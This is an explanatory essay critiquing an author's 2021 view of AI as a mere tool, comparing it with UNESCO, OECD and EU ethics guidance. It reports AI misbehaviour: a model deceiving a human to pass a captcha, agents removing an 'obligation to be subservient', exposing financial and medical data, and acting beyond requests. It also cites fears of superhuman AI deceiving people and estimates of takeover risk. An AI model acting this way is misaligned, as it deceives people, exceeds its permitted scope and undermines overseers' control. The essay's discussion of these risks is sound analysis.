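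He meant the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, two months after his book came out. The work did take about two years, but experts drafted the text and governments then negotiated it, so it is not the survey of practice he described. It is also not legally binding. Much of it supports him, including its principles on fairness and human oversight and its call for governments to promote public understanding of AI.

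He was wrong that nothing came before it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, with sections on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Argentina is not a member but signed up to them at the same time. The same year, Anna Jobin and colleagues published a review of 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI.

Vivas could fairly object that many of these principles are too general to tell a developer what to check. But in April 2019, more than two years before his book, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published a detailed checklist. One item was whether people with disabilities or at risk of exclusion could use the system, which is almost exactly his question about the payment app.

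### Tools that act on their own

Vivas called AI a tool in 2023 and again in the June 2026 talk that Chiani reported. If a hammer breaks a window, somebody either swung it badly or made it badly. Calling AI a tool suggests that its dangers also come from bad use or bad design, as they do with the payment app and Cambridge Analytica.

Mariano Sigman, who co-wrote *Artificial*, said in an interview with Martínez Ron (2023) that an AI makes its own decisions within the limits of its programming, unlike a pencil, which does not decide to write, or a bomb, which does not decide to go off. He still called AI a tool and thought that people should fear it less.

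Martínez Ron asked Sigman about an AI that had got past a captcha, a test meant to keep programs out of websites, by convincing a human that it was a blind person. Sigman compared AI to children, who become good at deceiving and only later learn its consequences. The comparison is reassuring only if training also teaches AI those consequences, and training can instead reward a lie that completes the task and goes unnoticed.

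By 2026 companies were using language models for much more than writing. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps and can use other software. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework, including a case in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

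These cases fit poorly with the idea that AI is a tool whose effects depend on who uses it, because an agent can do harm that neither its user nor its maker intended. Llaneras (2026), in *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?*, described how a swarm of agents that summer did things nobody had asked for, and argued that machine intelligence and its dangers have the same source. The 3-SAT algorithm helps to explain this, since a model that can find a method nobody taught it may also find one that nobody would have allowed. If a model exposes someone's medical data, the harm to that person is the same whether the model really thinks or, as Vivas holds, only simulates thought.

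Santiago Bilinkis, Sigman's co-author, was much more worried than Vivas by then. According to Pulzo's *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos* (2026), from 30 October, he could not imagine what the world would be like in two years and would not want to be in our children's place. He is not gloomy about technology in general, and in an interview eight days earlier he said he hoped medicine would extend people's years of youth (Fleiderman, *Bilinkis sobre la IA*, 2026).

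Bilinkis fears an AI cleverer than people. El Ciudadano's *Alguien debería frenar esto* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would deceive them easily. He told Hadad (2026), in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*, that it is ridiculous to expect humans to set the rules for such a creature, but also that society still has time to debate limits. The two statements are compatible if people set the limits before anyone builds it. His argument also assumes that a cleverer machine would have some reason to deceive people, and intelligence alone does not give it one. The captcha case suggests one possible reason, since deception can help a machine finish an ordinary task.

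Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, took the opposite view, that there is no evidence of a danger to humanity. Menghini (2026) reported this in *No hay evidencia* three days after the news of the four OpenAI incidents. Those incidents do not refute Ditzend, because exposing data is far from ending human life. But nobody can observe an extinction in advance, so people have to rely on indirect evidence and judgement.

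Experts' estimates of the risk AI poses to humanity vary widely. Llaneras cites a survey with 2024 data in which half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that AI will wipe out all or nearly all of humanity before 2100 at 0.6%. Part of the gap may arise because the survey question also covered loss of control, which people could survive.

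The book came out in 2021, long before these incidents, so they don't count against it. Vivas can also fairly reply that people decide whether to build an agent, what data it can reach and who watches it. If OpenAI took months to find or disclose a serious incident, people failed, and "the AI did it" would be a convenient excuse. UNESCO's member states took the same position in 2021, when they agreed that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility.

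The reply settles who should be held responsible for the harm, but not how to prevent it. An employer can be responsible for an employee's actions without having chosen all of them, and an agent is more like an employee than a hammer in this respect. The OECD revised its principles in May 2024 to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, but they can do this in time only if someone notices the behaviour early enough.
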